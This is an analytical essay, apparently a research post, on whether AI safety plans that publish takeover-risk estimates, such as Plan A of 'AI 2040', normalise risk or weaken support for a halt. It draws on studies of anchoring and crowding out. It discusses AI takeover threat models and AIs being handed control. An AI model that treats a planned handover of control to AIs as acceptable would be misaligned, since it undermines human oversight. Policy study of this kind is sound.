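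He also guesses that a shutdown deal would be more likely to fail, because better AIs could help develop technology that makes a deal more stable, though he isn't confident of this. He grants that the first phase of a shutdown is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that governments following Plan A might misjudge the danger and let development go too fast. If he thought the deal was very unlikely to fail, he would rate the two plans as close, with the shutdown possibly ahead. Someone could prefer Plan A, as he does, and still be appalled by its 28 percent risk.

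Kokotajlo likes Plan A not only for safety reasons but also because AIs held at about the level of human experts could transform the economy, bringing "a lot of benefits without very much of the risks". He was describing a pause at that level, not the whole path to superintelligence, but a listener could easily miss the distinction.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander comes closest to saying how much risk he would accept. Each year of delay lowers the risk from AI, but it also leaves people exposed for another year to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. Alexander would stop delaying when another year would add more risk than it removed, which he thinks means a delay of decades, not centuries. By that reasoning, the acceptable risk from AI is whatever remains at that point, which might be 1 percent or 20 percent. Shlegeris used a different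 standard, objecting partly to companies imposing the risk on everyone else. A treaty between governments would meet some of that objection.

### Can readers tell the difference?

Shlegeris warned his 2023 audience that he would "blend between talking prescriptively and descriptively" and said he hoped this wouldn't confuse anyone. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had already complained that the talk's title made the plan sound more like a consensus than it was.

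*AI 2040* did confuse people. Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts, describes the scenario as an optimistic forecast and thinks readers can't tell what its authors want from what they expect. The scenario ends with humanity handing control to AIs in 2040, and Ngo asks whether the authors chose that ending because it was the best they could imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to sell. He would prefer a far slower handover, because most people would have no chance to understand and consent to this one. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the authors would also prefer a slower handover, so readers who thought 2040 was their ideal date misunderstood them.

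Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, similarly complained that scenarios blur description, prediction and advice into one story. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the scenario's authors accuse him of misrepresenting them on several points but concede this one and say they wish they had done better. They call the blurring an inherent difficulty of the format, but still prefer scenarios to ordinary policy papers that make no real claims about the future.

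Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he feels a bit bad about the confusion. His rule is that everything in the scenario is a prediction except the key recommendations, which the authors discuss in a supplement. In the story, for instance, foreigners receive smaller payments from the new AI wealth than Americans do. The authors predict this but would like the payments to be equal in the long run. Few readers would guess that preference from the story. If people who work on AI policy have trouble telling the authors' wishes from their forecasts, a congressional aide with half an hour to read the scenario probably will too.

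Ngo then makes a complaint very close to the objection. He points out that the authors have recommended faster progress than almost anyone else wants, perhaps because they thought nothing slower was politically feasible. He worries that this has helped make better outcomes look infeasible, and that opponents can now portray even staunch safety advocates as wanting rapid progress. Ngo knows the project well, and his criticism doesn't assume that the authors were dishonest. But it concerns the speed of development, and he doesn't claim that the authors' risk estimates will make people more tolerant of risk.

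Those estimates seem to have attracted little attention. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* predicts five points that most people will take from the scenario, and none is a probability of takeover. It also lists the leading criticisms. One is that alignment is too hard for anything less than a full pause, but nobody's main complaint seems to be that the plan accepts too much risk. Estimates that most people never hear can't do much to change what the public finds acceptable, though they could still affect the researchers and officials who read the supplements.

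It is also somewhat unclear how the authors want people to use Plan A. Alexander got the idea of using it as a minimum standard from Kokotajlo, who told him it is "supposed to be a floor". This standard sets no maximum for takeover risk. But Alexander would ask even a politician who proposes a ban on data centres for a vision of where AI leads that is as good as Plan A. People could therefore use the standard to reject a measure that many halt advocates would welcome, because its sponsors haven't said what happens afterwards.

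### What halt advocates made of *AI 2040*

Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written. He hopes it might lead governments to a shutdown instead, but that depends on people being especially competent and lucky. Governments would have to start on a course that he thinks ends badly and then abandon it in time.

Other halt supporters were less generous, and mostly argued that Plan A would fail. One, replying to Lifland, wrote that a shutdown needs only a simple rule against training new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea. Plan A needs officials to keep making fine judgements about which systems are safe while companies keep up their momentum, and this commenter thought nobody had worked out how to write rules for that. Kokotajlo shares the worry, and told 80,000 Hours that Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI they mistake for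 safe, probably early on. Another commenter doubted that dozens of companies would all consistently apply the best safety methods for years, and thought that AIs aren't gaining the abilities that alignment research lacks.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement, who had only skimmed the scenario, said it fell short because researchers could keep publishing new methods, one of which might make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Ideally, the reader would dissolve the AI companies and make it illegal to pay anyone to do AI research. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to a harsher version if there were the political will for it.

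A different commenter proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines inside them. If the treaty then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading AIs again. This proposal directly addresses Lifland's main argument against a shutdown. One of the authors said the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips might confer little advantage under Plan A and a large one in a world that had given up its other chips.

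The authors' commitment to Plan A is therefore fairly loose. Kokotajlo says he might switch to advocating something like a shutdown if it proved more feasible and stable, and that good evidence that treaties can last for decades would be a strong argument for it. He told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. Yet he told 80,000 Hours that the recommendations try to balance what is best against what is possible, and that nobody knows what will be politically possible in a few years. Halt advocates can fairly object that if nobody can forecast feasibility, it is a poor reason to hold back a stronger demand. Kokotajlo also expects a shutdown to break down, which is a better reason because it would apply even if a shutdown became popular.

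In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, on LessWrong, a reader asks for a bill that would advance Plan A, so that they can urge their local representatives to support it. A supporter of a halt replies that Plan A has more ways to fail and that handing over to AIs in little more than a decade would be abhorrent. They add that recent political momentum favours a shutdown anyway, and suggest using it for that. *AI 2040* evidently made at least one reader want to lobby for a slowdown. Without it, that reader might have asked for a shutdown bill, or might never have thought of writing to a politician about AI.

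## Does hearing a risk figure change how much risk people will accept?

If a plan's risk figure becomes a standard, it will probably do so without anyone deciding it should. Psychologists have studied a similar effect, called anchoring, since 1974, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published its best-known demonstration. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number where the wheel stopped. Then they asked the participant to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, and paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

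### How easily a number moves an estimate

Anchoring has held up unusually well in replications, unlike many famous results in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. For anchoring, they gave people a number that was clearly too high or too low, then asked them to estimate the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest, the distance from San Francisco to New York or the number of babies born each day in the US. The effect appeared for every question in every sample. The answers of the high and low groups were 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations apart, depending on the question. The original study found a gap of 0.93, but that figure is an average over 15 questions and comes from a different design. Two other effects in the project, in which a glimpse of a flag or of banknotes was supposed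 to shift people's politics, did not replicate.

All four anchoring questions were trivia with correct answers. Klein and colleagues suspected that the effect varied between samples partly because some people knew more about Everest or Chicago than others. *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer's commentary on the project, warns against generalising from a single set of materials. But nobody can look up the probability of AI takeover, so an anchor should shift estimates of it more easily than estimates of Everest's height.

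A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people's estimates of AI risk are very easy to change. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it first gave people from the same sample some examples of probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times smaller. An institute employee commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* wrote that the size of the difference had surprised the team, but expected experts to be less affected because most of them already had a view.

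The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so anchoring may explain only part of the drop. Still, people whose answers can drop from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million don't have a settled view of the danger for a safety plan to weaken.

A detailed plan might also lower people's estimates of the risk without giving any figure. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 48 percent and the first bet's was 50 percent. They apparently started from the 90 percent and adjusted too little. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people tend to be too optimistic about any plan that needs a series of things to go right.

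Plan A of *AI 2040* needs a deal between the United States and China, a reliable count of chips, regulators who can recognise a dangerous model, and several other successes. A reader who thinks each step is 90 percent likely should put the chance of seven all succeeding below 50 percent, but will probably put it higher. This overestimate seems a better reason to worry about the scenario than its risk figures, which few readers see. But Tversky and Kahneman also noted that a vivid account of possible mishaps makes a venture seem more dangerous, and *AI 2027* vividly described a mishap.

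### Judges, prosecutors and dice

An irrelevant number can sway even professionals working in their own field. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a study in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months in prison. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer for the same crime, even though they knew that the "prosecutor" was a computer science student.

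In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the same three researchers told legal professionals in one study that the demand was random. In another, they had legal professionals throw dice that were loaded to total either 3 or 9. Those who threw a 3 sentenced a shoplifter to about 5 months on average, compared with about 8 months for those who threw a 9.

These results bear more closely on safety plans than the Everest results do, because a sentence has no correct length to look up. The judge is deciding how much punishment is right, much as a lawmaker might decide how much danger to allow. However, the judges were responding to a demand, and a planner who forecasts a 20 percent risk isn't demanding that level of risk.

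Some other numbers in the plans are much more like demands, such as the 1 percent of resources for safety in Plan D of *AI 2040* or the three months' delay in Hobbhahn's plan. If officials and executives negotiate over how long to wait or how much to spend, these figures seem more likely to influence the result than any probability of takeover.

According to Palo Alto University's summary of a review of anchoring in law, the side that names a figure first has the advantage, provided the figure is high without being absurd. The effect is somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones. A counter-offer helps, but does little to weaken the first figure's influence. Legal caps on damages, meant to limit awards, can themselves become anchors. Halt advocates could therefore present their own comparison early, such as the accident risk that regulators permit at a nuclear plant. They might also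 be wary of any law that sets a maximum takeover risk, because companies could come to regard the maximum as normal.

### Do warnings help?

Telling people that a number is worthless does little to reduce its effect on their answers, as the dice studies show. In 1996, Timothy Wilson and colleagues similarly found that warning people in advance that a number might sway their answers didn't remove the effect.

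Asking people to argue against the number works better. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. When the researchers also asked why that price might be wrong, it influenced the valuations much less. They suggested that people who consider a number mostly think of facts that fit it, and need prompting to think of facts that don't.

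Lifland is honest in saying he is "very much not confident" in his estimates, but this probably does little to stop them from influencing how much risk readers accept. A list of reasons why the true risk might be far higher or lower would help more. Halt advocates who criticise a plan in detail already supply the reasons it might be higher.

### Estimating a danger and putting up with it

Almost all of this evidence concerns the estimates people make, but the objection to harm-reduction plans depends on people becoming more willing to tolerate the danger.

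A voter might want AI development to stop because they think the chance of takeover is 5 percent and would tolerate only 1 percent. This voter then hears about a plan that carries a 20 percent risk. If the figure raises only their estimate of the risk, the case for stopping gets stronger, but if it raises only the amount of risk they will tolerate, they may stop objecting.

Hearing a risk figure could easily raise both a voter's estimate of the risk and the amount of risk they will tolerate. Suppose a voter objects to a plan because their estimate, *e*, is higher than their tolerance, *t*. If anchoring moves both the same fraction *k* of the way towards the plan's figure, the gap between them shrinks from *e* − *t* to (1 − *k*)(*e* − *t*). The voter still objects unless *k* is 1, because the gap is still positive. To win this voter over, the plan has to raise their tolerance by at least *e*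 − *t* more than it raises their estimate.

Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, came fairly close to measuring how much a number changes what people will tolerate. They asked members of a Norwegian web panel to choose between ten healthy years followed by ten years with a particular illness or disability, and a fully healthy but usually shorter life. The researchers adjusted the length of the healthy life until the person found the two equally good, which showed how many years that person would give up to avoid the illness. They chose the starting length at random, from 10 to 20 years.

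Each extra year in that first offer raised the final answer by 0.19 years, though the offer should have made no difference. This result is for 411 people and excludes 73 others whose answers suggested that they hadn't understood the task. Including them roughly doubled the effect, so confused or inattentive people may be easier to anchor.

Dividing the gap between people's answers by the gap between the numbers they saw gives a rough way to compare the studies:

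| Study | What people judged | Gap between the anchors | Gap between the answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | A fact | 55 points | 20 points | 36% |
| Mussweiler and colleagues | A prison sentence | 22 months | almost 8 months | about 36% |
| Augestad and colleagues | Years of life to give up | 10 years | 1.9 years (3.7 with everyone included) | 19% (37%) |

Suppose the voter's estimate moves 36 percent of the way towards 20 percent, and the voter's tolerance moves 19 percent of the way. The estimate rises from 5 to about 10 percent, and the tolerance from 1 to about 5 percent, so the voter is now slightly further from accepting the risk. Even if tolerance moves 37 percent of the way, it reaches only about 8 percent, and the voter still objects. This is only an illustration, because the starting figures are invented and nobody knows whether these ratios carry over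 to AI. But it shows that evidence of strong anchoring doesn't automatically support the objection.

The plan's figure would affect people differently if they already think the risk is greater than 20 percent, because it would lower their estimate while raising their tolerance. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience for a talk at Harvard gave an average estimate of about 50 percent before the talk. The median AI researcher gave 5 percent in a 2023 survey that asked a similar question. Plans may therefore mainly reassure the people who are already most frightened, which would fit Shlegeris's account of how he came to find 10 to 20 percent "chill". However, someone whose estimate falls from 50 percent to 40 is still unlikely to be content with the risk.

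Economists have also had trouble reproducing anchoring when people state a preference. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that an arbitrary starting price changed how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. People's tolerance for risk may well be harder to shift than their estimates of it.

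Augestad and colleagues also found that the first offer changed how many years people would give up but hardly changed how they ranked the eight illnesses. If risk figures work the same way, a person who has become more tolerant of risk would still choose the safer of two policies when both are available.

### When people hear that something is risky

Outside research on anchoring, people mostly respond to a higher stated risk with more caution. *Payment in challenge studies* surveyed the public about trials that deliberately infect volunteers with a disease. People thought volunteers should get more money when the stated risk was higher, and more for a risk of death than for a risk of side effects. In another survey experiment, *Cognitive and Affective Processing of Risk Information*, about 800 people chose where a driver should pick them up. Those who saw information about risk were less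 likely to choose three of the four places. These are small, familiar dangers, and people in the second study could choose another place. A high figure for takeover risk might similarly push people towards a halt, if they know that a halt is an option.

The wording can matter as much as the number. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people. When one programme "will save 200" for certain, most people prefer it to a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme is described as "400 will die", more people choose the gamble. Klein and colleagues still found a clear effect, though it was about half its original size. Lifland's estimate for Plan A can likewise be stated as a 72 percent chance of avoiding takeover or a 28 percent chance of suffering it. It is hard to say which wording would help Plan A, because people disagree about whether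 a slowdown or a halt is the safe choice.

Two other experiments seem closer to normalization than the wheel of fortune experiment does. In one, which Klein and colleagues also repeated, people ticked a box to report how much television they watched. When the boxes covered higher amounts, more people reported watching over two and a half hours a day, apparently because they took the range of boxes as a guide to what was usual. Similarly, a table of plans with risks from 28 to 75 percent might make 28 percent seem low.

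In the other experiment, *Information about peer choices shapes human risky decision-making*, people played a game in which they chose a number of pumps, with more pumps meaning more risk. Before choosing, they saw what other players had supposedly done, and this affected their own choices. A published plan similarly tells readers that well-informed people are prepared to consider going ahead, which might affect readers' tolerance for risk even if they never notice the percentage. However, the players had no reason to think that their peers were appalled by the risk, whereas readers of Greenblatt or Kokotajlo can find out that these writers are.

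### What nobody has tested

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives different groups different probabilities of AI catastrophe and then measures how much risk they would accept. The closest studies of AI test something else. At the Harvard event, 89 people estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe before and after the talk on AI extinction, and their estimates rose by 6 points on average, but the survey did not measure how much of that risk they would tolerate. It also had no comparison group, and people who attend such a talk are hardly typical.

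Plan authors can't assume that a higher estimate will make people demand a stop. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The Social Change Lab's British trial had similar results.

People's general attitude to risk probably matters too. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with about a fifth of a point more agreement that AI development should continue. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people's tolerance for AI risk comes partly from a general attitude, which a single figure in a safety plan is unlikely to change.

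The missing experiment could use a method from medical research. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, participants imagined having a 60 percent chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis and a treatment that would cut this to 20 percent. The researchers then raised or lowered the treatment's own risks until participants changed their minds about taking it. A person's tolerance is the highest risk they would still accept, and it is separate from any estimate of how dangerous the treatment is.

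Researchers could randomly assign people to see a plan with a 5 percent takeover risk, the same plan with a 20 percent risk, or no plan. Everyone would give their own estimate of the danger, the highest risk they would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and their view of a halt. The researchers would need to vary the starting point of the question about acceptable risk, since Augestad and colleagues showed that it can also be an anchor. An online version with a few thousand people would be fairly cheap, and either side of this dispute could run it.

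### Which plan is in the middle?

A plan can also affect people's choices by changing what they compare. In 1989 the consumer researcher Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes. He and Tversky later found that buyers split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, but 57 percent chose the mid-priced camera when an expensive third model was available. Simonson thought people like the middle option because it is easy to justify, and he found a stronger effect among people who, like politicians, expected to explain their choice to others.

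Greenblatt's five plans are ordered from the most political will to the least, so which plan falls in the middle depends on which others are listed. Almost nobody would choose Plan E, so it makes sense to do the exercise both with and without that plan.

| Options on the list | Without a halt | With a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Plans A to E | Plan C | Between Plans B and C |
| Plans A to D | Between Plans B and C | Plan B |

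Greenblatt's list of five options leaves out a halt, which moves the middle of the list half a place towards the riskier plans. That shift might mean months for safety work instead of a year or more. Halt advocates can fairly complain about this, and adding a halt as a sixth option would fix it. *AI 2040* already includes one as Plan S.

Adding a halt to the list might not make the halt itself more appealing. In the camera experiment, the option that benefited was the one that had been the most expensive until a more expensive one was added. Plan A is the most demanding of Greenblatt's plans, so adding a halt would make Plan A look more moderate. The halt would become the most extreme option, which the compromise effect doesn't help. To make a halt look moderate, somebody would have to campaign for something harsher, such as the proposal from one of *AI 2040*'s readers to destroy the factories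 that make advanced chips.

However, lawmakers can't choose among these plans the way shoppers choose among products, because they can't simply decide how much political will there is. Greenblatt also doesn't control which options lawmakers see. AI companies can add options at the other end of the range, including having no rules at all, and each one moves the middle back towards that end.

### Asking for a halt first

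People can also be more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. Everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed. Among students asked only about the zoo trip, 17 percent agreed. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face effect, and Oliver Genschow and colleagues reproduced it in Germany in 2021. Cialdini proposed that when someone backs down from a large request, people feel they should make a concession in return.

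By this logic, an advocate should ask for a halt, accept the refusal, and then ask for Plan A or for stricter safeguards inside companies. In 2023, Leahy and Alfour kept hearing the opposite advice, that an extreme demand would spoil the chances of a feasible one. The same logic also suggests that publishing only the milder plan wastes an opportunity, because its supporters have no larger demand to back down from.

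But a second experiment by Cialdini and colleagues makes this much harder to apply to AI. When one person made the large request and a different person made the small one, the large request no longer helped, and fewer students agreed than when they heard only the small request. MIRI and PauseAI ask for a halt, while Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project write the milder plans, so a senator who turns MIRI down has no reason to see Greenblatt's plan as a concession.

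One group could make both requests, but it would have to be willing to settle for the smaller one. Halt advocates who think Plan A would probably end in takeover can't sincerely offer it as a compromise, and planners who prefer Plan A would be asking for a halt they don't want. Unlike a trip to the zoo, a new law also has opponents with lobbyists. And the technique produces agreement only to the smaller request, since none of the students who went to the zoo had agreed to two years of counselling.

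## Does proposing a milder measure weaken support for a stronger one?

Cialdini's students heard the large request first, but halt advocates worry more about people who hear a small request first and then see no need for anything drastic. Social scientists call it crowding out when offering a weaker measure reduces support for a stronger one. They have studied it mostly in climate policy, where the stronger measure is usually a carbon tax.

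### A carbon tax with a cheap rival

In 2019 three behavioural scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on whether offering a milder policy reduces support for a stronger one. In most of them, people decided whether to pass a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The milder policy was a nudge, which steers people without forbidding anything. It would make electricity companies put customers on a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. In the early experiments, one group could only pass the tax or do nothing, while another could pass the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Fewer people chose the tax in the second group, even though they could have chosen both.

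| Who took part | Milder measure | Support for the tax without it | Support for the tax with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | Green energy nudge | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people online, same wording | Green energy nudge | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people online, who read more about the tax's costs | Green energy nudge | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people online, who read more about the tax's costs | Green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
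| 400 people online, who read more about the tax's costs | Retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
| 409 people online, who decided on the tax either before or after the nudge | Green energy nudge | 61% | 43% |
| 321 alumni of a public policy school, who did the same | Green energy nudge | 76% | 59% |

The green energy nudge reduced support for the tax by 8 to 19 points, though the two smallest drops could be due to chance. The researchers pooled all the climate results and estimated an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. This is modest compared with the anchoring effects that Klein and colleagues measured, which were at least four times as large.

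The last row is the most relevant to AI safety plans, because their likely readers include people who work on policy. The researchers emailed 4,455 alumni of Carnegie Mellon's public policy school, and 641 completed a survey on energy and pensions. More than half had held a job in which they influenced policy. The alumni's support for the carbon tax fell about as much as other people's, including among those with policy experience.

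The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. It did reduce support for a costlier pension policy, an expansion of Social Security, from 59 to 41 percent. A milder measure seems to reduce support only for stronger measures against the same problem.

Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the green energy nudge, which was roughly 86 percent in either order. If AI policy works similarly, campaigning for a halt won't make milder plans less popular, so this result doesn't support Leicht's fear that talk of a pause will hurt modest laws. Halt advocates do have some reason to fear that milder plans will reduce support for a halt.

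### Reading about a measure and voting on it

The details help the planners' case more than the headline result does. In the experiment with two nudges, everyone read about one of the nudges before deciding, including people who could vote only on the tax. Among those people, 45 percent supported the tax after reading about the green energy nudge and 44 percent after reading about the retirement nudge. Reading about the green energy nudge, and even rating how well it would work, made no real difference. Support for the tax fell to 26 percent only among people who could pass the green energy nudge.

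The nudge probably reduced support for the tax because it let people reject the tax and still feel that they had done something about emissions. When the tax was the only option, rejecting it meant doing nothing, and the researchers told people so.

A lawmaker who has read Greenblatt's plans but has only a halt bill in front of her must still choose between a halt and nothing. If a colleague introduces a milder bill, perhaps one that requires Hobbhahn's two precautions, she can vote against the halt without looking careless. Halt advocates therefore have more reason to worry about bills based on the plans than about the plans themselves. The plans can lead to such bills, though, because somebody has to work out a milder measure before anyone can propose it. At least one reader of *AI 2040* has already asked for a bill to support.

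Plan A of *AI 2040* is a harder case, because a government can't both stop AI development indefinitely and resume it on a timetable. Some people who would choose a halt over nothing will choose Plan A over a halt because they think it's better. Halt advocates would then lose support without anyone having been misled.

Plan A also differs from a nudge in that it demands much more, including a treaty with China, inspections of data centres and a worldwide pause in training. People in the carbon experiments rated the nudge much less painful than the tax and generally believed, wrongly, that it worked at least as well. The researchers suspect that people exaggerate what an easy measure can do because they want to avoid a painful one. Someone with that motive would find Hobbhahn's short list, or a promise by companies to spend 1 percent of their resources on safety, far more tempting than Plan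 A.

### Admitting how little the milder measure does

In their last experiment, the Carnegie Mellon team tried to prevent crowding out. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people decided on the tax first and 60 percent when they decided on the nudge first, a drop again small enough to be due to chance. But when the researchers added that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions, because most of them come from other sources, support for the tax was 72 percent. It was 73 percent when they instead said that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message clearly changed support for the nudge, which stayed around 80 percent.

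Being honest about a measure's limits can protect support for a stronger one without reducing support for the measure itself. This is a reason to publish risk figures. If Greenblatt or Lifland described their plans without saying how much danger would remain, readers could more easily imagine that the plans solve the problem.

The figures aren't quite equivalent to the researchers' warning, though. Lifland estimates that Plan A cuts the risk of takeover from 75 percent in an all-out race to 28 percent, which sounds like a large reduction. A halt advocate would want readers to compare the 28 percent with the risk under a halt, but *AI 2040* gives no figure for Plan S, its version of a halt. Lifland thinks Plan A is safer than Plan S, so his figure might not help halt advocates anyway. They could try the researchers' other message and make a halt seem less burdensome. For example, they could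 point out that MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using the AI models they already have.

*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) suggests presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. That would suit precautions inside companies, which planners could describe as things to do while governments negotiate. It suits Plan A less well, because Plan A isn't meant as a step towards a permanent stop.

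### Feeling that enough has been done

People's own actions can also crowd out their support for a policy. After the shutdown of the Fukushima nuclear plant, many Japanese households tried to use less electricity. Werfel surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan for *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) and randomly chose some to report what they had done to save energy. Those people were less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, especially if they had done a lot.

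According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, people who had filled in the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax than people who hadn't. They also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities. Reporting an easy and unrelated action, such as recycling one item in the past week, had a smaller effect that could have been chance, but among people who thought recycling was important, the drop was 15 percent. Werfel told Stanford News (2017) that people who felt they had "done enough" didn't want the government to make them do more, whatever their politics. Another survey experiment, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), found a similar effect in the agricultural sector.

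Werfel's result doesn't apply to most people who read a safety plan, because they haven't done anything yet. It might apply to a lawmaker who has already voted for annual safety reports, or to an engineer who has joined a company's safety team. This makes it easier to believe Alfour's complaint that the safety community keeps inventing respectable alternatives to campaigning, because those alternatives may make people feel less obliged to do more, as well as taking up their time.

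In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes reduce support for strict laws. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about measures such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described what companies might do instead. The descriptions varied in whether all companies or only half took part, and in whether the commitment was strong, such as 70 percent recycled content in plastic containers, or weak, such as 30 percent. Even modest programmes reduced support for strict government rules in all three groups.

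The number of companies that took part mattered more than how much they promised. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) describes, supporters of regulation prevailed 68 percent of the time when companies did nothing, 16 percent when every company made a weak commitment, and 4 percent when every company made a strong one. Some of this drop is reasonable, because a ban has less left to achieve once companies have reduced their plastic. But the weak commitment required less than half as much recycled content as the strong one and still removed most of the pressure for a law.

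For AI, this points to a danger in Hobbhahn's list that has little to do with its risk estimate. If every leading company adopted his two precautions, officials might lose interest in anything stricter, even though Hobbhahn considers the precautions a bare minimum. But the companies would have to adopt them first. Malhotra and his colleagues described commitments made by the same industry that a law would restrict, whereas most harm-reduction plans come from outsiders who can't commit companies to anything.

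### Learning about solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a better comparison than a nudge, because a nudge is pleasant and harmless and a plan with a double-digit risk of takeover is not. Geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for instance by brightening clouds over the sea. It wouldn't remove the greenhouse gases that cause the warming, and it carries its own risks. Opponents of research on it often argue that people will stop caring about emissions if they hear that scientists have a backup. They call this moral hazard, after the tendency of people with fire insurance to be less careful about fires.

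Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, found signs that learning about solar geoengineering increases support for a carbon tax. They surveyed 1,571 American adults online in June 2020 and gave about half of them a short, illustrated account of solar geoengineering. Everyone then said how they would vote on a carbon tax of $15 a ton, which would cost the average person about $10 a month. Of those who had read the account, 68.7 percent supported the tax, compared with 65.5 percent of the rest.

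That gap could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant, at 3.5 points, only after Cherry and colleagues adjusted for people's other answers, including how well they thought the tax would work. They asked that question after showing people the account, which might have influenced the answers, so adjusting for them can distort the result. The raw figures are safer to rely on, and they show no sign of crowding out. The rise was also confined to people with egalitarian or communitarian outlooks, who mostly supported the tax already, while support barely changed among people with hierarchical or individualist outlooks.

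Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran a more careful test. In earlier surveys, people could often guess what the researchers were interested in, and some apparent effects of geoengineering might have come from any mention of the climate. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hid their purpose by giving each of 2,284 Americans three texts, two of them about abortion and gene editing. The third was about solar geoengineering for some people, ordinary ways of cutting emissions for others, and racism for the rest.

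They also tracked whether participants donated money they had earned in the survey to a climate charity or clicked on a link to a climate petition.

| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about cutting emissions | Read about geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
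| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the effects of the geoengineering text was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could also rule out a change of more than about 0.21 points in support for the tax, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. The Carnegie Mellon team's average effect was twice that, so this experiment was large enough to detect an effect of that size. But nobody could donate more than 30 pence, and the sample was better educated and more liberal than the country's population.

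Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports a field experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people. The experiment measured support for a large American environmental charity. Messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal made little difference to that support compared with ordinary climate messages, except when the messenger or the framing was extreme.

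Other results are mixed. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, one survey found that learning about geoengineering didn't change people's willingness to pay taxes, and a German survey found that it made people more willing to invest in cutting emissions. A 2019 experiment by Raimi and three colleagues found that reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, and Cherry and colleagues report that this happened when the text presented geoengineering as a major solution. A 2017 experiment found that learning about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air could reduce support for climate policy, apparently because climate change then seemed less of a threat. A 2022 experiment found no such reduction after controlling for the effect of merely mentioning the climate.

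It isn't clear why a backup plan would make people more concerned, but perhaps dimming the sun sounds so alarming that they conclude the problem must be serious. *AI 2040* could have a similar effect, because it proposes inspecting the world's data centres and still forecasts a substantial risk of takeover. A plan that promises safety with little sacrifice is more likely to reassure people. The effect may also depend on who presents the plan. A chief executive who cites a plan as proof that the companies have the risk under control might do more harm than the plan itself.

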